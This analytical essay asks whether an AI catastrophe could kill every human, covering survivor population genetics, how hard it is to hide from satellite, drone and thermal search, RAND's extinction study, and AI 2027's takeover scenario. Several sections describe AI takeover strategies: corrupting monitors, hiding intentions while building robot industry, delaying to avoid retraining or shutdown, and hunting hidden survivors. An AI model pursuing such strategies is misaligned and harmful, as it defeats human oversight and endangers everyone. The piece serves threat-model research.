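Estimates of the minimum viable population also assume that nobody is trying to kill the population. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Perhaps 5,000 people lived there when the British settled in 1803, so a population of about that size had survived about ten times as long as Shaffer's 1,000-year test requires. Within about 30 years, killings, disease and the loss of their land had reduced the Aboriginal Tasmanians to a few hundred, though thousands of their descendants are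 alive today.

Flather and colleagues point out that North America had three to five billion passenger pigeons in the nineteenth century, and the species still became extinct, mostly because people hunted the birds and cut down their forests. The northern elephant seal nearly became extinct too. *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* estimates that its effective population size was 12,856 before commercial hunting, which left a few dozen animals at most. There are now more than 200,000, but only because the hunting stopped. A few hundred people might recover in the same way if an attacker went away or broke down, but their genes would hardly affect whether they survived if it kept pursuing them.

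### Survival without industry

A population of 5,000 could survive for centuries by farming or fishing and still be unable to make a bicycle, let alone a computer chip. Industry needs enough people that some don't have to grow food, and enough customers to keep a specialised factory busy. Nobody knows the smallest population that could support industry, but it is surely far larger than the smallest that could have healthy children.

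At 1 percent growth a year, 5,000 people would take about 530 years to reach a million. At 0.1 percent, closer to the average before modern medicine, they would take about 5,300 years. Books and scrap metal would help them rebuild, but paper rots, and earlier generations have burned the coal and oil that were easiest to reach.

Survivors who never rebuilt industry would still keep the species alive. But this outcome could count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would have permanently lost most of what it might have achieved.

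### Whether the last one percent matters

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

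The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the 1 percent recover, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. Parfit expected two groups to agree that losing this future would matter, but for different reasons. Utilitarians would regret losing all the happiness that future people would have had. Others care more about science, art and moral progress than about total happiness, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries.

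Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, blames the usual answer on gut feelings, which keep people from considering the distant future. But people can also disagree with Parfit after careful thought. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, argues that, other things being equal, a world where a couple has a third child is no better or worse than one where they don't. If that is true of every possible future person, their absence is not a loss in itself. The remaining loss is the death of the last 83 million people, which is terrible but much smaller than the death of the first 8.2 billion.

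Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, discussed the same percentages in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Some people had objected that an AI could never reach isolated tribes in the Amazon or survivors in ruined cities. Goedecke replied in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that these people nearly concede the argument, because someone who expects AI to kill 99 percent of people should support the same policies as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

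Goedecke is right about policies that would prevent the catastrophe altogether. A treaty that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would prevent 82 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed 99 percent of people, and 83 million if it killed everyone. That difference is too small to change a sensible government's decision about signing.

Parfit's distinction matters when people must choose which disaster to guard against. Suppose a government can halve either a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills 99 percent of people or a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills everyone. Counting only people now alive, the first choice prevents about 41 million expected deaths and the second about 4 million. But if survivors of the first disaster would recover fully, the second choice also protects everyone who would live later. The second choice is then better if more than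 about 74 billion people would otherwise live in the future, which is less than 600 years of births at today's rate. The same reasoning supports building refuges and seed stores, which might keep a catastrophe from ending humanity even though they do nothing to prevent it. McMahan (1986) made a similar argument about nuclear deterrence, that asking whether Americans would be better "red or dead" leaves out the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

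Parfit's gap also depends on what happens to the survivors. Survivors of a nuclear war would have the planet to themselves, but survivors of an AI takeover might live only as long as the AI allowed, with no chance of rebuilding. For someone who cares most about future science and art, that could be almost as bad as extinction.

Goedecke also makes the factual claim that an AI able to kill almost everyone would probably be capable enough to "finish the job somehow". Genetics gives this claim little support if 99 percent of people die, because the 83 million survivors would be about 20,000 times the median minimum viable population in Traill's survey. An agent could not simply leave so many people to die out.

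## How hard it is to stay hidden from a searcher

An agent that could not wait for the survivors to die out would have to find them. It would look for signatures, meaning traces that reveal people, such as heat, smoke, radio signals or cleared land.

Many survivors would be scattered but not hidden. The small farmers who could best live through a collapse mostly live in villages that are already on maps. Google has published the outlines of about 1.8 billion buildings in Africa, Asia and Latin America, which its software traced from satellite images. An agent with that map would have to search only for people who had left their homes or whose homes were not on it.

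### What people give away

Meeting the body's daily needs leaves traces. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat. A wood fire burning a kilogram an hour gives off about 40 times that, plus smoke. People who fetch water from the same stream every day wear a path to it.

Phones and radios give off signals that a receiver can trace. *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) describes a test in which a drone zigzagged over an area of 400 by 400 metres and detected all five phones there within 13.5 minutes. People can avoid this by leaving their phones behind, but that makes it harder to find or warn other groups. Trade also leaves records, and even a group that pays in cash has to trust the trader not to talk.

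Farming is the hardest activity to hide. Fifty people living on grain need about 10.5 tonnes a year. Without fertiliser, a hectare might yield one tonne, so they must plant at least ten hectares. A square field of that size is about 320 metres on a side and fills more than 100 pixels in free images from the US Landsat satellites, at 30 by 30 metres per pixel. Small plots under scattered trees are harder to spot, but they yield less and take more work.

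Foragers clear almost no land, but a group of 50 might need 200 square kilometres to feed itself, and its members must know how to forage. With a hidden store of grain, they need neither the land nor the skill until the grain runs out. Hiding therefore usually leaves people with less food, and the best-hidden groups are likely to be small, hungry or both.

### What sensors could detect in 2026

The US satellite company Vantor (2026) can photograph 3.5 million square kilometres a day at a resolution of about 30 cm, and can return to the same spot up to 15 times a day. It would need six weeks to photograph all the world's land once, even if the sky were always clear. Clouds hide more than half of the land at any moment. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, and can pick out buildings and clearings but not a person standing still.

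A hut covers a couple of hundred pixels in a satellite image with 30 cm resolution, but a person seen from above covers only a few and is easy to confuse with a bush. Satellites are therefore much better at finding where people live than at finding people. Coverage is improving quickly. Vantor plans satellites that could photograph a place every 15 minutes from 2027, and others with 20 cm resolution from 2029. Defense One (2026) reports that the company's images have already captured a submarine surfacing, which is extremely difficult to spot, and that its competitors are expanding too.

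Satellites that look for fires are also getting better. Google Research says existing ones often miss fires smaller than a football pitch. In July 2026 Muon Space launched the first three operational satellites of FireSat, which can detect a fire five metres across (Muon Space, 2026). The full system should check everywhere on Earth at least every 20 minutes. A family's cooking fire is still much too small for it to detect, but it would probably detect a farmer burning off a new field.

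Trees hinder a searcher more than distance does. Leaves block visible light and body heat, and sunlit branches can be as warm as a person. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) reports that ordinary thermal images are generally not good enough to find people in dense forest. Its method combines many images taken from slightly different positions, so the leaves blur and the ground behind them becomes clearer.

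*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes the method's best field result, a drone that found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. But the drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and moved at only one metre per second, and its eight flights covered about six hectares in total. The people also stayed still and were warmer than their surroundings.

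At that rate, searching the whole Amazon rainforest, about 5.5 million square kilometres, would take more than 700 million flights. No rescue service could make that many. An agent with a million drones, each making ten flights a day, could do it in about ten weeks, although people could move into areas it had already searched. How well a forest hides people therefore depends largely on the searcher's industrial capacity.

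Faster searches miss more. Venkat and Anjali flew a camera 117 metres above a trail and had software mark the 16 places in each frame most likely to contain a person. The marks included a walking person in up to 92 percent of frames, but included someone who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes in only zero to 7.5 percent, depending on the clip. They also describe a real search for a missing hiker, where software that had done well in tests examined 18,759 frames and produced no useful lead. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

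Ordinary cameras are nearly useless in the dark. In *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), three detection programs found only 2 of the 759 people in 300 night photographs taken by drones. Thermal cameras work well at night, so a searcher would use both kinds.

Rock and water hide people better than leaves do. A few metres of rock block light, heat and most radio signals, but cave dwellers need fresh air and have to come out for food, so a searcher can watch the entrances. Seawater also blocks light and radio, so navies listen for submarines. A submarine's crew eventually has to surface for more food.

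Most of these tests come from rescue work with cheap equipment, and armed forces have better sensors that they don't describe in public. But few of the people in the tests were trying to hide.

### People who hid for decades

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, held out on Lubang, a Philippine island only about 25 km long, for nearly 29 years after Japan surrendered in 1945. He started with three companions, one of whom gave himself up in 1950. In 1954 soldiers on a training exercise ran into the group by accident and killed another. Police killed the third in 1972 while he and Onoda were burning villagers' rice.

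The Japanese authorities sent search parties, but they wanted to bring the men home. Aircraft dropped leaflets and letters from the men's families, which Onoda took for enemy tricks. In 1974 a Japanese traveller found him after looking for only four days, and Onoda surrendered when his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

Two other soldiers stayed hidden for about as long. Shoichi Yokoi hid on Guam until 1972, when local men checking their shrimp traps came across him. Teruo Nakamura was found on the Indonesian island of Morotai in late 1974, after a pilot noticed his hut.

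The Lykovs, a Russian family, fled religious persecution in 1936 and went to live in the Siberian forest, more than 150 miles from the nearest settlement. Nobody was looking for them in 1978, when a helicopter pilot trying to find somewhere to land geologists saw the furrows of the garden they relied on for food, in a clearing on a mountainside. Smithsonian magazine's *This Russian Family Lived Alone in the Siberian Wilderness for 40 Years* describes how close they had come to starving. Each year they debated whether to eat all their food or save some for seed. After snow in June 1960 killed their crops, the mother went without food so that her children could eat, and she died the following winter. The family also lost its rye and had to regrow the crop from a single plant. Agafia, the last surviving member, still lives in the wilderness but now has a satellite phone, which she uses every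 day.

Christopher Knight hid much closer to other people. In 1986, aged 20, he walked into the woods in the US state of Maine, and for 27 years he lived in a tent among several hundred holiday cabins. He lit no fires, even in winter (Worrall, 2017, *Why the North Pond Hermit Hid From People for 27 Years*). On the coldest nights he got up at 2:30 and walked around his camp to keep warm. Terry Hughes, a game warden, said a person could pass within a hundred feet of the camp without noticing it (Bangor Daily News, 2017, *Looking back on the dismantling of the North Pond Hermit's camp*).

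Knight grew no food, so he stole it in about a thousand burglaries. The cabin owners knew someone was stealing from them but could not find him. Hughes eventually set up electronic sensors in the woods and caught Knight breaking into a summer camp. The sensors worked because Hughes could predict that Knight would have to return to places where he could steal food.

Someone with a 50 percent chance of being found each year would have about a 1 in 134 million chance of staying hidden for 27 years. Knight's yearly risk must have been far lower, at least until Hughes began a serious effort to find him. However, these cases are famous because they lasted so long, and most of the Japanese soldiers who hid at the end of the war died or gave up within a few years. The record also leaves out anyone who was never found.

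### Peoples who avoid contact

Some Indigenous peoples choose to avoid outsiders, often because earlier contact brought violence or disease. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. In 2000 the organisation, which campaigns for their rights, knew of only about 70. It attributes the increase mainly to better monitoring and to more encounters forced by loggers, miners and others moving into the forests. Unconfirmed reports could bring the total to 225.

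*Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports that Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, lists 115 isolated groups but has confirmed the existence of only 29. Its 12 field teams spend days on foot in the forest looking for huts, gardens, tools and footprints, and the agency also uses aircraft. Officials avoid approaching the groups because a common infection could kill the people they monitor.

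Some groups make themselves harder to find. Salomon Dunu, a Matsés man from Peru, told Survival International that his uncontacted relatives cover their tracks with leaves and sticks when they hear someone coming. In 1998 Brazil recognised the Massaco territory based on such traces, before any outsider had seen the people who live there. Mongabay's *Calls for protection as new images emerge of uncontacted Amazonian tribe* (2025) reports that Funai has since released pictures of nine men from the group.

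Villages with gardens are easier to monitor. Walker, Hamilton and Groth (2014), in *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia*, used satellite images to measure the houses and fields of five isolated villages near the Brazil–Peru border. *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* gives precise locations for 28 communities, which the researchers found by looking for clearings where officials had reported a village.

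Moving a village hides people only for a while. One isolated Yanomami group left its village in late 2014, and for a year and a half nobody outside knew where it had gone. *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages* describes how satellite fire alerts led researchers to the new site. A closer image in May 2016 showed large gardens and a house with one more section than the group's old house. But this group was one of the two largest isolated populations in the Amazon. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* notes that the smaller ones leave only short-lived clearings and have set off no fire alerts.

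Several of these peoples survive even though outsiders know exactly where they live. The Sentinelese live on an Indian island about the size of Manhattan. They shoot arrows at people who land, and the Indian government has given up trying to contact them. They would have little defence against a state that wanted them dead.

In 1964 gunmen sent by local colonists killed at least 60 of the Juma, a people of Brazil, and the few survivors fled deeper into the forest. Missionaries who had been trying to reach the Juma for years made contact with them in 1967. So although uncontacted peoples are strong evidence that humans can live without supply chains, they are weak evidence that people could hide from a determined enemy.

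### Removing the last goats

Conservationists have often tried to find every last member of a population. Goats introduced to the Galápagos Islands were destroying the native plants, and from 1997 the national park and a research foundation worked to remove them from the largest infested areas. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) gives the results for two islands.

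| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Goats killed | 79,579 | 62,818 |
| Length of campaign | 64 months | 24 months |
| Share killed from helicopters | 15% | 89% |
| Cost per hectare | $110 | $9 |
| Cost per goat | $81 | $65 |

On Santiago, most goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove. The last thousand, little more than 1 percent of the animals, took a year and a half and cost $2 million, about a third of the whole budget. The final few cost over $10,000 each.

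The hunters on Isabela started with helicopters. When goats became scarce, they released more than 700 radio-collared goats, which sought out the remaining wild ones because goats are social. The hunters shot 3,439 wild goats that had joined a collared one, and another 1,085 during the same operations.

The campaign cleared northern Isabela, but when Carrion and colleagues wrote, goats remained in the island's south, where there is a small town, and on two other inhabited islands. People also brought goats back, sometimes to protest over fishing permits, and the park had recorded nine reintroductions since 2000. Removing six goats released on Santiago and monitoring the island cost more than $32,000.

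Other campaigns have failed because a few animals survived. In 2011 conservationists tried to clear rats from Henderson Island, near Pitcairn. Perhaps 60 to 80 of at least 50,000 rats survived, and within a few years the population had recovered. Australia has never managed to clear its mainland of rabbits, foxes or cats. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* treats an island's size and human population as the main limits on whether eradication is feasible.

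A large search area may not be enough to keep people hidden. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* found that larger eradications cost more in total but less per hectare. At the Galápagos rates, covering all the world's land would cost between about $130 billion and $1.6 trillion, less than the world's armed forces spend in a year. This estimate is rough because nobody has tried anything like it and much of the world has more cover than a volcanic island.

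Goats differ from people in other ways. Unlike goats, people would understand that someone was trying to kill all of them. They could post lookouts, travel at night, warn one another and destroy the searcher's machines. They could also work out how others were caught and avoid the same mistake. But goats need no fire, clothes or gardens, and they can live on almost any plant. They also breed much faster than people, so a searcher looking for people could work more slowly.

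### A simple model of the search

Suppose 800,000 people survive a catastrophe and hide in 16,000 groups of 50. If each group has a 50 percent chance of being found each year, and everyone in a group that is found dies, about half the remaining groups are lost each year and about one is left after 14 years.

Now suppose that 160 of those groups, one in a hundred, are much better hidden and face a yearly risk of only 5 percent. After 14 years about 78 of these are left, along with perhaps one of the others. The number falls to one only after about a century.

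If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of being found each year, about *N*(1 − *p*)ᵗ groups are still hidden after *t* years. That number falls to one when *t* = ln *N* / −ln(1 − *p*).

| Hidden groups | Yearly chance of discovery | Years until about one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 14 |
| 32,000 | 50% | 15 |
| 160 | 5% | 99 |
| 320 | 5% | 112 |
| 160 | 1% | 505 |

Doubling the number of groups from 16,000 to 32,000 gives them only one more year, while cutting the risk of being found from 5 to 1 percent gives 160 groups four more centuries. The claim that humans are too numerous to hunt down is therefore weaker than the claim that a few could hide extremely well.

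The risk could change over time, though. If a better sensor raised it from 5 to 20 percent after 30 years, the 160 groups would be down to one after about 46 years instead of 99. The survivors could also get better at hiding, but only if they learned how the searcher had found other groups.

Hidden groups can also die without anyone finding them. If hunger and illness destroyed another 5 percent of the groups each year, about one would be left after 50 years. If the groups instead multiplied at the Hutterites' rate, the decline would take more than 400 years. But growing groups need more food and land, which makes them easier to find. The model also leaves out extinction as a side effect, which requires no search.

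The length of the search matters most for the best-hidden groups. If the agent gave up after 20 years, or could not keep its machines running without human workers, about 57 of the 160 groups would still be alive. Together they would have around 2,900 people, few enough to count as extinction under the forecasting tournament's definition, but possibly enough to restart the population if the groups could find one another.

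## What an agent would need before it could do without people

Some of the hidden groups in that model last for decades or centuries, and an agent that pursued them would need machines that kept working as long. If its power stations and chip factories still relied on human workers, it could not kill those workers and keep searching for the survivors.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

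RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that AI could not wipe humans out, then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change. Vermeer writes in *Scientific American* that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. The team doubted that such numbers help policymakers, so it worked out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction.

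An AI could cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it gained control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction, because people are too scattered and there are too few weapons.

The team was less sure about disease. It could not tell whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but would not rule it out. The team thought such a pandemic could kill nearly everyone it reached, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them some other way. To act in the physical world, the AI would need either human helpers or robots that could do most kinds of work. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost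 certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

Deliberate warming with much stronger greenhouse gases met the team's standard, but ordinary global warming did not, since people could move towards the poles. The amount of gas needed is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, and the gases would last for centuries. The report calls this a true extinction threat, though it adds that AI's part in it is unclear. The clearest counterexample is therefore something that a human government with a large chemical industry might also manage, if it could hide the work from international monitors.

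| Scenario | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way found | Too few weapons for so many scattered people |
| Disease | Not ruled out | Isolated communities, and machines that fail as their operators die |
| Deliberate warming | Yes | Hiding a huge industrial project |

The report also notes that a capable attacker might combine methods, so that no single method had to kill everyone, and that a society that had already collapsed would cope badly with the next natural disaster.

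According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. a way to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and stay undetected.

Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

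The list fits an AI that attacks while people can still stop it. An AI that had already taken over would have much less need to deceive anyone. Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is why the objective is on the list. But the team did not study an AI whose industry kills people as a side effect. Control of physical systems and independence from human maintainers are harder to do without, because an agent needs machines to do the damage and needs them to keep running afterwards.

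Axios reported in September 2026 that the year's International AI Safety Report had judged current AI systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities mostly concern control and concealment, and an AI could acquire them through better software. To do without human maintainers, it would also need factories, mines and robots.

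### An attack that destroys the attacker

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this dependence protects people. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. Heninger points out that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would lose too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips that run AI last five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.

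A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but Heninger argues that it could not be confident that it could do them without trying. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Good robot hands would help, but most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade.

People could also see the AI practising. Heninger thinks it is much easier to tell whether an AI is running its own electricity grid or making computer chips than whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the existing experts to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of many people in many countries.

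The argument assumes that the AI cares about surviving. Heninger thinks this is fair, because the usual reason for expecting an AI to seize power is that it has long-term goals, which it can't pursue if it breaks down. An AI without such goals would have less reason to attack. Heninger accepts that an AI might still commit murder-suicide, since some humans do.

A reader of the post objected that Heninger had not considered how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the useful question was how long.

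### What still needed people in late 2026

Data centres need some staff, though few for their size. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. Software worked around nearly all of the faults, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, but software cannot physically replace a failed chip. Around 220 of the interruptions came from the chips or their memory. If each of those had permanently disabled a chip, then at that rate about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year, and half would be gone after seven years without replacements, which is close to Heninger's figure.

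Electricity would fail much sooner. Operators balance supply and demand on a large grid from minute to minute, and gas plants need a steady flow from pipelines that other people maintain. Without staff, most grids would probably go down within hours or days. Solar panels, however, can work for 25 years or more with little attention. A solar farm of roughly ten hectares with a large set of batteries could power a hundred servers with eight AI chips each, which together use about a megawatt.

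Chip making is the hardest part to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. In the factories, automatic carriers already move silicon wafers between machines, but people maintain the machines and work out why a batch has failed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to get its new Arizona factory running. It already owned the designs and knew the process, so its difficulties support Heninger's point about knowledge that nobody has written down.

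Robots do a lot of factory work, but mostly in places people have set up for them. Manufacturers installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. Most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements, and people install, program and repair them. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar pumping station and replace a seized bearing would be more useful to an agent than thousands of welding arms. In late 2026 no company or country could run the whole chain from mine to working chip without human labour.

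But an agent could survive for a while on a stockpile, without the whole chain. If 9 percent of its chips failed each year, it could keep 800 running for 50 years with about 3,600 spares, a tiny fraction of the millions that manufacturers sell annually. The spares would have to last in storage, and a few robots would have to install them and repair one another. This would be much easier than rebuilding the chip industry, so an agent that wanted only to outlive people might manage it long before it could replace them.

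But a few hundred chips on a solar farm could not hunt down survivors. The imagined search of the Amazon took a million drones, which would need factories, batteries and constant repairs. An agent that killed most people too early could be left barely able to maintain a small base and unable to reach the survivors.

Dependence also protects fewer people than Heninger's argument suggests. An agent that needs engineers, miners, lorry drivers and the farmers who feed them has a reason to keep those people alive, perhaps hundreds of millions in all. It has no similar reason to protect everyone else, except that the workers might stop working if it killed their families.

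### Automating the economy first

One reply to Heninger is that an agent could build its own industry before it attacked. AI 2027, a fictional but detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes how this might happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

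In the version of the story where the United States and China race, an American company called OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Agent-5, at the end of 2027. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup immediately, but people could probably still switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones for robot factories. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, while Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, about 22 times the rate at which manufacturers installed industrial robots in 2024.

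In the story, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal in 2029, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them both. It waits longer than a human plotter would, because each month makes it more certain to win. People grow rich, diseases disappear, and most of the public comes to trust it. In mid-2030, when humans are in the way of its expansion, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the people in bunkers and submarines, which the story covers in half a sentence.

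The story contains an answer to Heninger's point about detection. Governments and investors want the factories and pay for them, so Consensus-1 and its predecessors only have to hide what they intend to do later, not the factories themselves. They also learn each trade in the open, with human workers there to correct mistakes, so they never have to rely suddenly on untried skills.

How soon an agent could do without people depends on how fast the robot industry can double in size. An industry a thousandth the size of today's would need about ten doublings to match it. The human economy doubles about every 20 years. *AI 2027* assumes that a fully independent robot economy would at first double in about a year, and faster than that while it could still trade with people. It notes that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that some plants and insects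 double in weeks.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 200 years |
| 5 years | 50 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |

The comparison with a car factory is weaker than it sounds, because a car factory does not build more car factories. Its steel, chips and machine tools come from elsewhere, and a self-sufficient industry would have to make all of those too. Insects copy themselves completely, but nobody knows how to build machines that can. The industry would not have to make everything from the start, though. If robots could produce 99 percent of what they needed by weight, they could take the remaining 1 percent from a stockpile, each tonne of which would support a hundred tonnes of new equipment.

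Waiting is also risky for the agent, because people might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a rival. If there were a 10 percent chance of this each year, the agent would have only a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years, so it might be tempted to attack early if its build-up were slow. In the story this risk stays low because the AIs have corrupted the systems that monitor them and advise the officials who would have to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares how fast AI systems gain the ability to affect the world with how fast people improve their means of overseeing and stopping them. If the abilities grow faster, control becomes harder, but the paper points out that it has not necessarily failed.

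Kokotajlo and the other forecasters accept that they are guessing at the strategy of something more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median date for an explosion in AI capabilities had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the order of events doesn't depend on the dates. While an agent and people need each other, the agent has a reason to delay an attack until its industry is ready. This mutual dependence protects people only if they use the delay to find out what the agent wants or to make sure humans keep doing essential work.

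### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns about such risks, thinks RAND tested the wrong thing. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes two objections. The first is that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and that people cannot predict what something much cleverer than them would do. The second is that conquerors usually win by showing enough strength, and disabling enough of the opposition, to make people give up, and rarely by killing the whole population. An AI that had gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and as slowly as it liked.

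The objection about unknown methods is hard to assess because it would apply to any list of scenarios, however long. One commenter asked why the Observatory had not described a strategy that RAND had missed. The commenter also thought that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could kill everyone.

The argument about control is stronger, and we can test it against history. The Observatory's example is the Dutch surrender of May 1940. German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless.

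The figure is somewhat too low. German forces had invaded four days before they bombed Rotterdam, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting. With the other civilian deaths, the total was around 0.05 percent of the population. The Dutch surrendered partly because of the bombing, but also because their army was already losing and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The queen and the government escaped to London, and the Dutch navy and colonies stayed in the war. Still, killing about one person in 2,000 was enough for Germany to take control of the country.

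The occupation that followed supports the Observatory more than the surrender does. Most Dutch civil servants, policemen and railway workers stayed at their posts, so Germany could govern with relatively few officials of its own. The occupiers used the country's detailed population registers to find Jews, and killed about three-quarters of the roughly 140,000 in the Netherlands. In autumn 1944, after railway workers went on strike to help the Allies, the Germans blocked food shipments to the western cities. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that followed.

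The occupation also shows that control may not reach everyone. At least 25,000 Jews went into hiding, and roughly two-thirds of them survived, mostly because other people fed and sheltered them. The occupiers depended on Dutch workers who expected to live through the war. They lied to deportees about where the trains were going, because many more would have fled or fought if they had known. An agent that planned to kill everyone would have to keep that secret from its entire workforce until it no longer needed workers. The occupation ended after five years because armies from outside defeated Germany, but an AI that controlled the world would face no outside armies.

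Control would also help an agent with the problem Heninger raised. It could keep the engineers and miners at work while it built machines to replace them, and it would no longer have to hide the factories. This changes what the agent would have to do to meet RAND's four requirements.

| RAND's requirement | While people can still stop the agent | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Needed for a deliberate attack | Could form later |
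| Control of physical systems | Must gain it secretly or by persuasion | Already has it |
| Survival without maintainers | Needed before it attacks | Can build up with forced or paid labour |
| Persuasion and concealment | Essential | Needed mainly to keep people working |

RAND's practical obstacles therefore apply mostly to an AI that tries to kill everyone while it is still weak, and less to one that takes over first. But the Observatory's argument requires a worldwide and lasting takeover, which would be harder for an AI to achieve than taking the Netherlands was for Germany. Germany had the strongest army in Europe at the time, while an AI without forces of its own would have to build them, steal them or persuade people to lend them.

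### When the defenders have AI too

In the story *AI 2027*, one AI network becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions this in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025). In the story, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people are still defenceless against disease in 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

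Buterin estimates that a few such defences could together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner indoor air might cut it to a quarter, quick automatic testing might cut what remained to a third, and stronger immune defences might cut the rest by a third, a combined reduction of about 18-fold. Without immunity or precautions, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread. The calculation assumes that people install the equipment nearly everywhere, that the defences work independently of one another, and that nobody designs a disease to get around them.

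Buterin expects a robot economy to improve manufacturing so much that communities can make many more goods without global supply chains. A town that made its own medicines, filters and spare parts would be much less vulnerable to a supply cutoff than a modern city. But the same machines would help an agent, since an industry that can make most things in one place needs fewer human suppliers. Local production would therefore weaken both the premise that people depend on distant suppliers and Heninger's argument that an AI depends on people.

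Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing. He does not expect defences to bring people a clean victory, and he says a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

Let the agent's outcome be worth 1 if it attacks people and succeeds, *F* if it attacks and fails, and *Q* if it never attacks. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is greater than (*Q* − *F*)/(1 − *F*). Suppose living alongside people gives it 95 percent of what it could have without them, so *Q* is 0.95. If failure would mean its destruction, *F* is 0 and it should attack only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If failure would leave it in power with some damage, *F* might be 0.9, and any chance above 50 percent would be enough.

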